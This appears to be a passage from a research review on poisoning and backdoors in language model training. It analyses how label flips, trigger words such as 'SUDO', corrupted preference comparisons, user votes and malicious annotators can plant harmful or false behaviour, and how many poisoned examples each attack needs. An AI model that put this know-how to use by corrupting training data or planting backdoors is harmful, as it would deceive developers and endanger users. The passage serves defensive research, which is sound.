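An attacker who uses a trigger has no clean labels to outweigh, but a naturally rare situation usually has some. According to the counting argument, a model will change its answer once corrupted labels outnumber the clean ones. Gupta and colleagues tested this in 1,626 experiments by flipping labels in subgroups of three datasets. The most informative dataset contains about 269,000 internet comments, which four versions of BERT, a small language model, learned to classify as toxic or not. Each subgroup combined a topic with the correct label, such as non-toxic comments about Buddhists.

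In the strongest attack on these comments, the researchers flipped two thirds of the labels in a subgroup. A purely local learner would then get the whole subgroup wrong, but in the smallest subgroups accuracy fell by an average of only 4 percentage points. It fell by 48 points in a subgroup of 314 comments and by 79 in one of 5,541. The average loss was also small, at 9 points, in the smallest subgroups of a dataset of celebrity photographs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that when a subgroup is below a certain size, the model fails to extend the corrupted labels to the rest of it.

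The rarest groups were the hardest to corrupt, but this doesn't reverse the claim about scarcity, because the number of flips rose with the size of the group. The subgroup of 314 received about 209 flips and the subgroup of 5,541 about 3,694. A subgroup of 40 would have received 27. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a fixed number of flips would do in groups of different sizes. If the researchers had made only 209 flips in the larger subgroup, they would have corrupted less than 4% of its labels, which by the counting argument should have almost no effect. The result does contradict the idea that a local majority is always enough.

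The attack may have failed on the small subgroups for at least two other reasons. First, insults look much alike whatever their target, so thousands of correctly labelled insults on other topics may have kept the corrupted examples from changing the classifier's predictions. In a synthetic experiment by Gupta and colleagues, clean points from neighbouring groups had this effect in the simplest models. The second reason is how the researchers defined the groups. Of the seven tested subgroups with fewer than 314 comments, five consist of toxic comments. The dataset has 40 toxic comments about Buddhists and 314 non-toxic ones, so a learner that judged purely by topic would get the toxic ones wrong even without an attack. If the clean classifiers already misjudged many of these comments, an attack could not have lowered their accuracy much further.

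The results for the subgroup of 314 comments are harder to explain, because the same corrupted labels affected the four models very differently. The smallest model, BERT Tiny, lost 2 points of accuracy, while the larger BERT Medium lost 82. Whether 209 flips are enough therefore depends on the network as well as the data. A larger network may more easily treat comments about Buddhists as a separate category, which would make clean data on other topics less influential and let the network apply a corrupted label to the whole group. In the largest subgroups, the damage differed by only 2 points between models.

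Jagielski and colleagues did not meet this resistance when they poisoned small clusters, perhaps because the clusters came from the network's own representation of the inputs. Gupta and colleagues instead used labels that people had assigned. If the network does not already use such a category, the attacker has to supply enough examples to teach it both the category and the wrong answer.

### Dose and effect in preference data

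The best evidence from preference training on how the amount of corrupted data matters comes from *PoisonBench*, in which Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 21 language models on data that included corrupted comparisons. In one attack, they added a trigger to the prompt and rewrote the winning response to mention a chosen company, person or topic. They counted how often the trained model mentioned it in response to triggered prompts.

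With 3% of the comparisons corrupted, the results varied enormously. Averaged over four targets, the increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 in Qwen-1.5-14B. For three models and two of the targets, Fu and colleagues also varied the share of corrupted comparisons from 0.01% to 5%. They describe the relationship as log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of the frequency rises in a straight line as the poisoning rate rises. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the fitted line is

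$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ is the poisoning rate. Each additional percentage point of corrupted data multiplies the frequency by about four.

| Comparisons corrupted | Predicted frequency of mentions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

In Fu and colleagues' equation for this target, the first 1% of corrupted data raises the frequency by only a fifth of a percentage point, and nearly all of the effect comes between 3% and 5%. The equation has no sharp threshold, but in practice this looks much like a minimum dose. Fu and colleagues instead take the relationship to mean that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially. The equation is only a rough description, however, and the one for mentions of Trump by the same model fits less well, predicting an impossible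 frequency of about 190% at a poisoning rate of 3%. Fu and colleagues also raised the rate within datasets of fixed size, so the number of corrupted comparisons rose with it, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Fu and colleagues' comparison of triggers is more directly relevant to scarcity. When the trigger was "SUDO", corrupting 3% of the data raised mentions of Tesla by 97 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 99 in Qwen-1.5-14B. With the same number of corrupted comparisons, the trigger "please" raised them by only 7 and 3 points. The researchers observe that triggers which fit badly with the surrounding text tend to work better. Another likely reason is that many clean prompts contain "please" and have winning responses that do not mention Tesla, so the clean data contradict the backdoor.

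Fu and colleagues also showed that preference training can teach a model a rule that extends beyond its training examples. They added a year to every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 in the clean comparisons and 2024 or 2025 in the corrupted ones, where they had swapped the better and worse responses. After training, another model rated the helpfulness of Llama-3-8B's responses at about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and at 27 for 2024 and 2025. For 2026 and 2027, which had never appeared in training, the scores were 28 and 32. Llama-3-8B had evidently learned something close to "2024 or later". The effect generalised much less across wording. After training with the trigger "What do you think?", helpfulness fell by 48 points for that phrase but by only 2 to 19 points for six paraphrases of it.

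### When clean data make the backdoor learnable

In the experiment with years, the clean comparisons did not contradict the backdoor, and they also showed the model where the bad behaviour should stop. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a model could not learn the backdoor without such contrasting examples.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model on these lists. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it started out identical to the model that wrote them. The model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users or for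 nobody in particular, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone made no difference, and using 20 times as many of them produced at most 4% German answers. Replacing the clean lists with ordinary instructions also left the rate at zero. The model needed clean data of the same kind as the poison, but without the name or the trait.

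The effect also appears in data other than numbers with hidden signals. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples named birds by terms that had gone out of use since the 19th century. Training on these alone led Qwen3-8B to answer unrelated questions in a 19th-century style 8% of the time when the user was Michael, and adding 20,000 clean bird names raised this to 72%. The judge model that scored the answers was lenient, so the true rates are probably lower. In a third experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the test that graded its work, under a system prompt that asked it to pass the test by any means. Training on a mixture with contrasting clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 7% to 16%.

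Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with the trait, and it tends to attribute the trait to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the model predicts that a triggered prompt will bring out a fraction

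$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

of the trait. Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the pull of the original model, expressed as equivalent numbers of clean examples that contain only the task or only the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples produce 3% of the trait alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean ones.

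The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples. With unlimited matching clean data, $L$ approaches $n_p/(n_p+c)$, which has the same form as the expression for memorisation derived earlier. This limit is 25% for 500 poisoned examples and 3% for 50. The experiments showed a sharper threshold than the formula does. Among 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones never produced a German answer, while 500 produced German answers at a peak rate of 21% and 1,500 at 78%.

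Near that minimum, adding clean data could make the attack less effective. With 500 poisoned lists, the peak rate was between 10% and 24% with 25,000 or 50,000 clean lists, but no more than 2% with 200,000, when most batches contained no poisoned list. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the attack worked about equally well at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists.

A scarcity of clean data on the same kind of task can therefore hinder an attacker who uses a trigger. SilentCall suggests the same, since most of the successfully poisoned models trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones also misbehaved without the cue. Similar contrasts might also confine a corrupted preference that has no trigger, such as the one for bad medical advice in Puri and Prakash's reward models, to its own topic. This is a conjecture, because Clarke and colleagues did not use preference data.

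### Enough to teach the rule and enough to outweigh the clean data

Most of this evidence fits the idea that, to change a model's behaviour in one kind of situation, an attacker needs enough corrupted examples both to teach the network a general rule and to outweigh the clean examples that contradict that rule. This explanation combines results from separate studies, most of which did not use preference comparisons, and no experiment has tested both parts together.

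Suppose, for illustration, that teaching the rule takes 250 injected comparisons and that 90% of the clean labels in each region favour refusal. If the larger of the two requirements determines how many comparisons the attacker must inject, the numbers are as follows.

| Clean comparisons in the region | Injections to outweigh them | Injections to teach the rule | Injections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
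| 0 | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 40 | 33 | 250 | 250 |
| 400 | 321 | 250 | 321 |
| 20,000 | 16,001 | 250 | 16,001 |

Over most of this range, an attacker still needs fewer corrupted comparisons when a region has fewer clean ones, but below about 310 clean comparisons the number needed stops falling. An attacker who can only flip labels may be unable to corrupt a smaller region, because a region of 40 comparisons has at most 40 labels to flip. In the purely local model, flipping 17 of them was enough.

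The minimum number of corrupted examples ranged from a few dozen to about 1,000 in the experiments above, depending on the behaviour, the network, the learning rate and the batch size. It should be lower where the network already treats the situation as a distinct category, and higher where the corrupted examples have little in common. The number needed to outweigh the clean data depends on how many clean comparisons contradict the rule, including any on other topics. This is why the upper bound from Nika and colleagues, which assumes every clean comparison must be outweighed, grows in proportion to the dataset, while a backdoor in pretraining took 250 documents at every scale.

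One important result does not fit this account well. Rando and Tramèr concluded from their RLHF experiments that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of corrupted comparisons, even though no clean comparison contained their trigger. Their attack had to persist through a further training stage, in which the policy learns from the reward model's scores and never sees the corrupted comparisons.

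## From a corrupted reward model to changed behaviour

A corrupted reward model affects users only if its scores change what the policy writes. For that to happen, the policy has to receive relevant prompts during reinforcement learning and write the wrongly rewarded response often enough for training to make it common. A situation that is rare in the comparisons may also be rare in the training prompts, so the scarcity that makes the reward model easy to corrupt could also keep the corruption from changing the policy.

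### Prompts and exploration

Suppose the policy can either refuse or answer questions about one rare poison, and the corrupted reward model scores answers higher by $\Delta$. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers, and $q$ the share of training prompts that concern the poison. In a purely local policy, which has a separate parameter for the log-odds of answering in each situation, training raises this parameter at a rate proportional to

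$$q\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta-\beta u)$$

where $u$ is how far the log-odds have risen so far and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The rise stops when $u$ reaches $\Delta/\beta$, which does not depend on $q$. If $\Delta$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, long enough training would take the policy from answering 0.1% of the time to answering 96% of the time, however rare the prompts are.

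Rarity matters because training time is limited. The time the policy needs to reach 50% is inversely proportional to $q$. If we ignore the penalty, a policy that starts at 1% takes about 8 times as long as one that starts at 10%, and a policy that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long as the one that starts at 10%. A policy that almost never writes the response has almost no chance to learn that the response earns a high reward.

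In practice the policy learns from a limited number of samples, so it may never produce an answer for the corrupted score to reinforce. If 40 training prompts concern the poison, the policy writes eight responses to each, and one response in a thousand is an answer, a pass over the data would produce 0.32 answers on average. About 73% of one-pass training runs would contain none.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for language models in general. Reinforcement learning is slow when the variance of the reward among the responses that the starting policy is likely to write is low on average, even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. In the example above, this variance is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, which is close to zero when the policy nearly always refuses. But the theorem averages over all training prompts,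 so it doesn't bound how fast the policy changes in one rare situation.

A corrupted reward model can still change behaviour in situations that are rare in policy training. A real policy shares parameters between situations, so it may learn how to answer questions about the poison from rewards on other topics. The developer may also choose the prompts for reinforcement learning separately and include many on dangerous subjects. If the developer instead reuses the prompts from the comparisons, an attacker who injects comparisons also adds relevant prompts to reinforcement learning, while one who flips labels does not. Some systems also use the reward model after deployment to choose among several responses to each user. It then scores responses on whatever users ask about, however rare the situation was in policy training.

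The most direct test would use one corrupted reward model and vary only the number of relevant prompts in policy training. The main experiments on poisoned preferences did not do this, so they test the argument only indirectly.

### Where the reward model changed and the policy did not

Rando and Tramèr started this line of work by planting a "SUDO" backdoor in Anthropic's harmlessness data. They trained a reward model on the corrupted comparisons, then used it to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

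Corrupting 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, was enough to mislead the reward model. In the version with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, while accuracy without the trigger hardly changed. (The 75% and 44% given earlier match the averages of this model and one with 13 billion parameters.)

Rando and Tramèr tested the policies by adding the trigger to 224 prompts and scoring the responses with an uncorrupted reward model. Policies of both sizes became clearly more harmful only once about 5% of the comparisons were corrupt, and they were more harmful still at 10%. They stayed harmless on prompts without the trigger.

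Between 4% and 5%, the smaller reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell only from 30.4% to 28.2%. A reward model that ranked about 70% of triggered pairs wrongly was therefore not enough to corrupt the policy. The fraction of pairs a reward model ranks wrongly is a poor guide to its effect on the policy, as the theorem by Razin and colleagues would suggest.

As the corruption increased, the reward model's margins in favour of harmful responses also grew, so the policy gained more reward by writing them. The number of triggered prompts in policy training grew too, because Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would reuse the prompts from the comparisons. They suggest that these additional prompts helped the policy discover the rewarded behaviour, which is the argument about rare prompts. Because the margins and the number of prompts rose together, the experiment cannot show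 how much each mattered.

The attack depends on the assumption that the developer reuses prompts from the preference data for policy training. If the developer wrote new prompts, "SUDO" would not appear in any of them, so it would not trigger the reward model to reward harm. A corrupted preference about a natural topic could still take effect, because the new prompts might include that topic. By contrast, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data in the reinforcement learning set planted a backdoor in training that used verifiable rewards and no reward model.

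Policy training made the attack harder, but when the attack succeeded, policy training also spread the behaviour to new prompts. Rando and Tramèr trained other models only to imitate the winning responses in data with 5% and 10% corruption. The backdoor in these models did not work on new prompts, whereas after PPO it worked on prompts and topics absent from training.

### A second pass over the prompts

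Rando and Tramèr also trained a policy for two epochs, or passes through the data, with 3% of the comparisons corrupted. The attack succeeded, although one epoch had not been enough. The backdoor was still weaker than the one from a single epoch at 5%, so they concluded that the share of corrupted data matters more than the number of corrupted comparisons.

This test does not settle whether the number or the share of triggered prompts matters more. At 3%, the dataset contains about 1,280 triggered prompts, so the policy trained on triggered prompts about 2,550 times in two passes. At 5%, it trained on them only about 2,130 times in one pass, yet its behaviour changed more, which seems to favour the share. But the second pass at 3% repeated old prompts, and the policy may learn less from those than from new ones. The reward models also differed. The one trained at 3% still ranked 38.2% of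 triggered pairs correctly, against 28.2% for the one trained at 5%, so the weaker backdoor at 3% could come from a weaker reward signal.

The share could matter in policy training for a reason that does not apply to the reward model. Most prompts in this dataset ask for something harmful without the trigger, and the reward model still rewards refusing them. Until the policy learns to treat the trigger differently, training on these prompts probably makes it refuse triggered requests more often too. It would then write fewer of the harmful responses that the corrupted reward model could reinforce. This would explain why an attack can need a certain share of the prompts even though no clean comparison contradicts the backdoor, but nobody has tested the explanation.

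### Narrow and "oracle" attacks

In most of these experiments, Rando and Tramèr randomly chose which comparisons to corrupt. They also tried an "oracle" attack, which used an uncorrupted reward model to find the comparisons with the largest difference in harmfulness, and a narrow attack, which corrupted only conversations about murder. The table gives the smaller reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

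| Comparisons corrupted | Random | Oracle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

At the lowest rate, both kinds of selection did worse than random choice. After the narrow attack, the reward model scored the less harmful response higher in most pairs. At 3%, both did better than random choice, and by 5% there was hardly any difference. Rando and Tramèr describe the methods as comparable overall.

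The test prompts covered all kinds of harmful requests, so the 54.4% accuracy at 0.5% mostly measures whether 212 corrupted comparisons about murder changed the reward model's scores on other subjects. Accuracy on murder prompts alone may have been much lower, so the result does not show that a narrow attack fails on its own topic.

Concentrating the attack on one topic did help with the policy. A narrow attack succeeded at a 3% poisoning rate, where a random one had failed after a single pass. The policy often complied with triggered requests about murder but much less often with requests about other harmful subjects. This is probably because about 1,280 triggered prompts on one subject are a much larger share of the prompts on that subject than of the whole dataset.

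Murder was not a rare subject in this dataset, though, since the narrow attack at 5% used more than 2,100 conversations about it. The experiment supports the idea that an attacker gains by concentrating corrupted data, but it provides little evidence about a subject with only 40 prompts. An attacker who could only alter existing conversations would have at most 40 triggered prompts on such a subject, about a thirtieth of the number in the successful narrow attack.

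### When the policy already writes the response

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, come closest to testing exploration. Their attacker wants the policy to mention a chosen company, organisation or group, such as Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They tried 24 attacks, using six targets with both sentiments on two datasets. They injected 2,000 comparisons into Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6% of the original number) and 3,500 into a larger dataset built from Reddit (1%).

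The researchers trained the policy by best-of-N selection for three rounds. In each round, the policy generated 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model selected the highest-scoring one, and the policy was trained to imitate the selected responses. This method makes the role of exploration easy to see, because the reward model can select only from responses the policy has generated. If the policy generates a certain response 1% of the time, that response has a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is 3%.

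The setup also made it easier for the policy to explore responses that mention the target. Before the first round, the policy was trained to imitate data that included some of the injected responses, so it had already learned to mention the target occasionally. Because the injected comparisons used ordinary prompts from the whole dataset, nearly every prompt in policy training gave the policy an opportunity to mention the target.

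Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of responses with the desired mention rose over the rounds and reached at least 10%. By this measure, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. The table shows five of the 24, including three that failed. The third column shows how often the reward model scored an injected response above the one that had originally won.

| Target and sentiment | Dataset | Preferred by reward model | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 3 |
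|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, positive | Helpfulness | 94.1% | 11.6% | 72.6% | 99.9% |
| Refugees, positive | Helpfulness | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 99.7% |
| Coca-Cola, positive | Reddit | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Shell, negative | Reddit | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| Pfizer, negative | Helpfulness | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

When the policy made the desired mention more than 5.3% of the time before the first round, the attack succeeded in all 12 cases. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably need a policy that already made such mentions. But six of the other 12 attacks also succeeded, including one that started at 0.8%, so 5.3% is not a minimum.

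The starting frequency clearly matters, but it is not the only factor. Favourable mentions of refugees and of Coca-Cola started at almost the same rate, and both reward models strongly preferred them, yet one spread to nearly every response and the other hardly spread. The reward models may have differed in a way that the third column does not show. That column measures their preferences on polished responses by PaLM 2, a larger language model, whereas in training they scored the policy's own attempts.

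A policy that often mentions the target is not enough either. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used an uncorrupted reward model to choose among the corrupted policies' responses, it seldom picked a response with the desired mention until most of the candidates contained one. In all but one of the successful attacks, the corrupted reward model preferred the injected responses at least 82.8% of the time. The exception, negative mentions of Coca-Cola, had a rate of 71.4% and only just passed the 10% mark.

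A developer who follows the reward during training might not notice that the reward model is corrupted. In *Aligning to Illusions*, reward models trained on randomly swapped labels chose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were swapped, a clean reward model scored the chosen responses no higher than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores for its choices still rose as it had more responses to choose from.

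### Training without a separate policy stage

With DPO, the policy trains directly on the comparisons, which contain both the rare situation and the wrongly preferred response. Neither has to come up again in a later stage, so the argument that rare prompts protect the policy does not apply. This may partly explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues could plant a backdoor with about 213 well-chosen comparisons from the same harmlessness data.

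DPO has its own drawback for an attacker, because it can raise the margin without making the preferred response likely. For example, training might make the preferred response 150 times less likely and the rejected one 3 million times less likely. The margin would rise by about $10\beta$, but the policy would write the preferred response less often than before.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) used DPO to train two models on preference data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the prompt concerned AI and the preferred response expressed a negative view of it, while the other response gave similar information without that view. Both models learned to favour the attacker's response in nearly all of these pairs, but their behaviour changed much less. On new prompts about AI, the share of responses expressing a negative view rose from 1%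 to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers measured the preference only on the training pairs, so we cannot tell from their results whether the models memorised those pairs or learned a general preference that still left negative responses too unlikely to be written. Testing the models on new pairs could show which happened. The researchers also trained each model only once, so some of the difference between 30% and 7% could be chance.

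Theory gives another reason to expect resistance when the attacker's target is far from what the model already does. Nika and colleagues conclude from their bounds for simple policies that the further the target is from the starting policy, the more DPO tends to stay near that policy, compared with RLHF. The starting policy therefore still matters in DPO, even though DPO does not need exploration.

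### Votes from a single user

An attacker with much less access can also solve the exploration problem. In *LLM Hypnosis*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) consider an ordinary chatbot user who can write prompts and vote responses up or down but cannot write the responses. Their simulated attacker asks the model to choose at random between an ordinary statement and a false one. The model writes the false statement about half the time, although it would hardly ever do so unprompted, and the attacker upvotes it when it appears.

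The researchers mixed 200 such votes with 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on all 2,000. They used KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from single votes instead of pairs. The false statements were of two kinds:

- descriptions of two invented animals, the "wag" and the "drizzle", as real species from the African jungle
- made-up financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day or Apple's cancellation of the iPhone 17

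In a third version of the attack, the votes rewarded computer code that skips a standard security check.

In multiple-choice questions, the model picked the false statement about the invented animals 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure was 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question the researchers later asked. For the financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model chose the insecure code 53% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

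In the financial news experiments, 100 votes were enough to produce a statistically significant effect. When the researchers mixed such votes with 100 times as many ordinary examples, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time. As in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of corrupted examples mattered more than their share of the data.

The attack was much less effective when the model wrote its own answers. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but it did not repeat the invented facts or the false news in any of the standard tests, which used up to 2,000 malicious votes among 5,000 examples. With 5,000 malicious votes among 10,000 examples, 16% of its answers were false. A single user could plausibly cast 200 votes, but 5,000 would be much easier to notice.

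The effects were also smaller with DPO. For the invented animals, the paper reports 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers after 200 malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but the multiple-choice figure is less than a quarter of the lowest one for KTO.

### Do invented facts succeed because nothing contradicts them?

No ordinary user gives feedback about wags, so the clean data contain nothing to counteract the attacker's votes. The high multiple-choice scores seem to confirm that an attack is easy where clean feedback on the topic is absent. Hillel and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary feedback fails to dilute the attack because the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while most clean feedback pushes it in unrelated ones.

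The comparison between the kinds of statement only partly supports this. The invented animals gained at most 60 percentage points and the financial news about 47, although the model already had a good deal of information about Apple and the stock market. But the news started from a much higher rate, and the ordinary feedback probably contained little about these particular stories either, so it may have contradicted hardly any of either kind of fact.

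The open-ended answers are harder to reconcile with the explanation. If a lack of contradiction were enough, the model should have described the wag as a real animal when asked about it, but it answered as it would have before the attack. The insecure code did appear in open-ended answers, even though the model could also write the secure version. Hillel and colleagues suggest that getting a model to favour something it can already do is easier than getting it to assert a new fact against its existing knowledge. They think the resistance comes from earlier training and not from the clean feedback, so a count of clean comparisons would not measure it.

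Another of their experiments points to a further cause. When they let the attacker add plain questions with false answers directly to the training data, 200 examples were enough to make the model repeat the falsehood in 93% of its open-ended answers. The amount of clean feedback was the same as in the voting attack, but the prompts were different. In the voting attack, the user could get the model to write the falsehood only by asking it for a random choice, and the model did not carry the rewarded falsehood over to ordinary questions.

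The absence of contradicting feedback therefore seems to help the attacker, but it is not enough on its own. To measure how much it helps, researchers would have to repeat the attack on the same false statement with different amounts of clean feedback that contradicts the statement. Hillel and colleagues varied only the amount of general feedback.

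## Dangerous requests and unusual agent tasks: how thin the data are and what has been tested

The model had no clean feedback on the invented animals in Hillel and colleagues' attack. But developers deliberately collect data on some dangerous requests and unusual agent tasks, where a corrupted preference could do more damage.

### Dangerous requests in public preference data

The harmlessness comparisons that Rando and Tramèr poisoned make up about half of a larger Anthropic collection. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that the collection has 42,000 comparisons about harmlessness and 44,000 about helpfulness.

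The share is this high because Anthropic paid people to provoke bad behaviour. Workers tried to get a model to help with harmful goals, such as planning a bank robbery, or to use toxic language (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). After each message they saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, which counts as the worse response in training.

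The conversations therefore tended to get worse as they went on, which Bai and colleagues think is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. If both responses to a request are harmful, comparing them does nothing to correct a corrupted preference for answering over refusing.

Dutta and colleagues ran a classifier over the prompts in this dataset and found 8,578 with violent intent, about a fifth of the total, though the number depends on the classifier's cut-off. In the purely local model, if 90% of the labels favoured refusal, an attacker would need about 3,400 flips to overturn the majority in a region of that size, compared with 17 in the region of 40.

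But "violent" covers many kinds of request. The test prompts that Dutta and colleagues print include one about robbing a casino and one about killing a goldfish. In another prompt, the user asks two general questions about murder and then asks what ricin is. A developer who sorted conversations by their first question would file this one under murder and miss it when counting comparisons about poisons.

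How well such a collection covers a particular poison or weapon depends on what its writers thought of. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 workers to make Anthropic's models misbehave. About 50 workers made 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each. The workers saw a short list of example topics but chose their own, and the researchers encouraged them to stay within their tolerance for risky material. The researchers did not know what expertise the workers had.

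A malicious worker could exploit this. In the earlier example, one toxicologist controlled all 40 labels about a rare poison because the developer had assigned them. Here a worker could gain the same control by being the only one to raise the subject. Each task consisted of five conversations, typically each on a different topic. A worker who asked about the same poison in one conversation per task would have about 125 conversations on it, with a comparison after each turn. Most conversations had one to four turns, so the worker might contribute 125 to 500 comparisons.

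It is harder to find out how often annotators disagree about these requests. Ganguli and colleagues gave the workers no definition of harm and found low agreement among raters about whether an attack had succeeded. But the raters judged whole conversations, so we can't use their ratings to estimate the share $p$ in the counting argument, which concerns individual comparisons.

Other public datasets differ widely in how many dangerous requests they contain. Wu and colleagues used a set of 30,000 pairs of answers with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, built from votes on online comments, covers only helpfulness. Developers may also train on only part of a dataset. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used 9,369 of Anthropic's safety comparisons, filtered with a safety classifier, in its clean DPO stage.

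We cannot tell from these counts what the leading developers train on now. An outsider cannot work out from OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, how many comparisons concern weapons or poisons, or how often the annotators agreed.

### Comparisons of agents' work

Agents act over many steps, for example by writing files, calling tools or clicking through websites. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 comparisons from a service where users ask two unnamed coding agents to build the same website and vote for the better result. They released 6,390 of these with records of the agents' work, to their knowledge the largest open collection of its kind.

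All the comparisons concern web development, in seven categories that include games, brand sites and data applications. None involves an agent that moves money or manages someone's email. Chi and colleagues removed ties, websites that failed to build, and votes by users who spent less than one minute or more than ten on the websites. These filters improve data quality but also remove some unusual cases.

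The users compared finished websites, not the steps that produced them. An agent that did something dangerous while building an attractive website might well win the vote. Even many votes on agents' work may therefore do little to offset a corrupted preference about one risky action.

Chi and colleagues trained a reward model on another 20,160 comparisons, which are private. It predicted 70.2% of the votes when given a record of a computer-use agent trying out each website. It may have missed the rest because people disagree or because it judges websites poorly, so this figure does not measure disagreement either.

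Datasets for simulated robots are much smaller. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses expert comparisons of recorded movements that are each 100 time steps long. Two of the datasets have 500 pairs and the others have 100. In the smaller datasets, one corrupted comparison is 1% of the data.

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers generate preference labels automatically. In *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (2025), GPT-4o is shown the correct answer and ranks ten candidate next steps for a task on a computer screen. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) builds each comparison from an expert's action and an action that the model in training proposes at the same point.

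Comparing long trajectories instead of single steps makes a rare step harder to corrupt, but also harder to protect. Suppose two trajectories differ by the same amount at each of 30 steps, and the attacker cares about only one of those steps. If the other 29 differences follow no pattern across comparisons, they act like the private features in the earlier model of memorisation, with $\rho=29$. One corrupted comparison then moves the margin for the attacker's step by only a thirtieth of what the model learns for the whole pair. It takes 29 corrupted comparisons to move it by half. Clean comparisons are diluted in the same way.

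### An attack on violent requests from angry users

The attack by Dutta and colleagues targets violent requests from angry people, a dangerous situation that could arise naturally. They used GPT-4.1 to write 4,700 angry messages for training and 560 for testing. To corrupt a comparison, they added an angry message to a violent prompt from Anthropic's harmlessness data and marked the more harmful response as better.

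They corrupted either 1% or 10% of the comparisons. In a dataset of about 42,500, that is roughly 425 or 4,250, which would be about 5% or 50% of the violent prompts. They chose the angry messages by grouping similar ones and taking the most typical from each group, which gave 100 messages at the 1% rate and 2,000 at the 10% rate.

After training each model with imitation and then DPO, the researchers tested it on 200 violent prompts with angry messages that it had not seen in training. They also tested models whose corrupted comparisons contained the word "SUDO" instead of anger. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 judged the responses harmful.

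| Model | "SUDO" poison, 1% | Angry poison, 1% | "SUDO" poison, 10% | Angry poison, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 20.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 38.8% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 71.7% | 51.2% | 85.6% |

The corrupted preference clearly generalised to new wording, but the success rates overstate the effect of training on anger. The Llama model poisoned with "SUDO" was not trained on angry messages, but it still gave harmful responses to nearly half of the angry prompts. The results include no model trained on clean data, so some of the harm may predate the attack, and some may have spread from the corrupted comparisons to violent prompts in general. Compared with the "SUDO" model, training on angry messages raised Llama's rate of harmful responses by about 24 percentage points at 1% corruption and 34 points at 10%.

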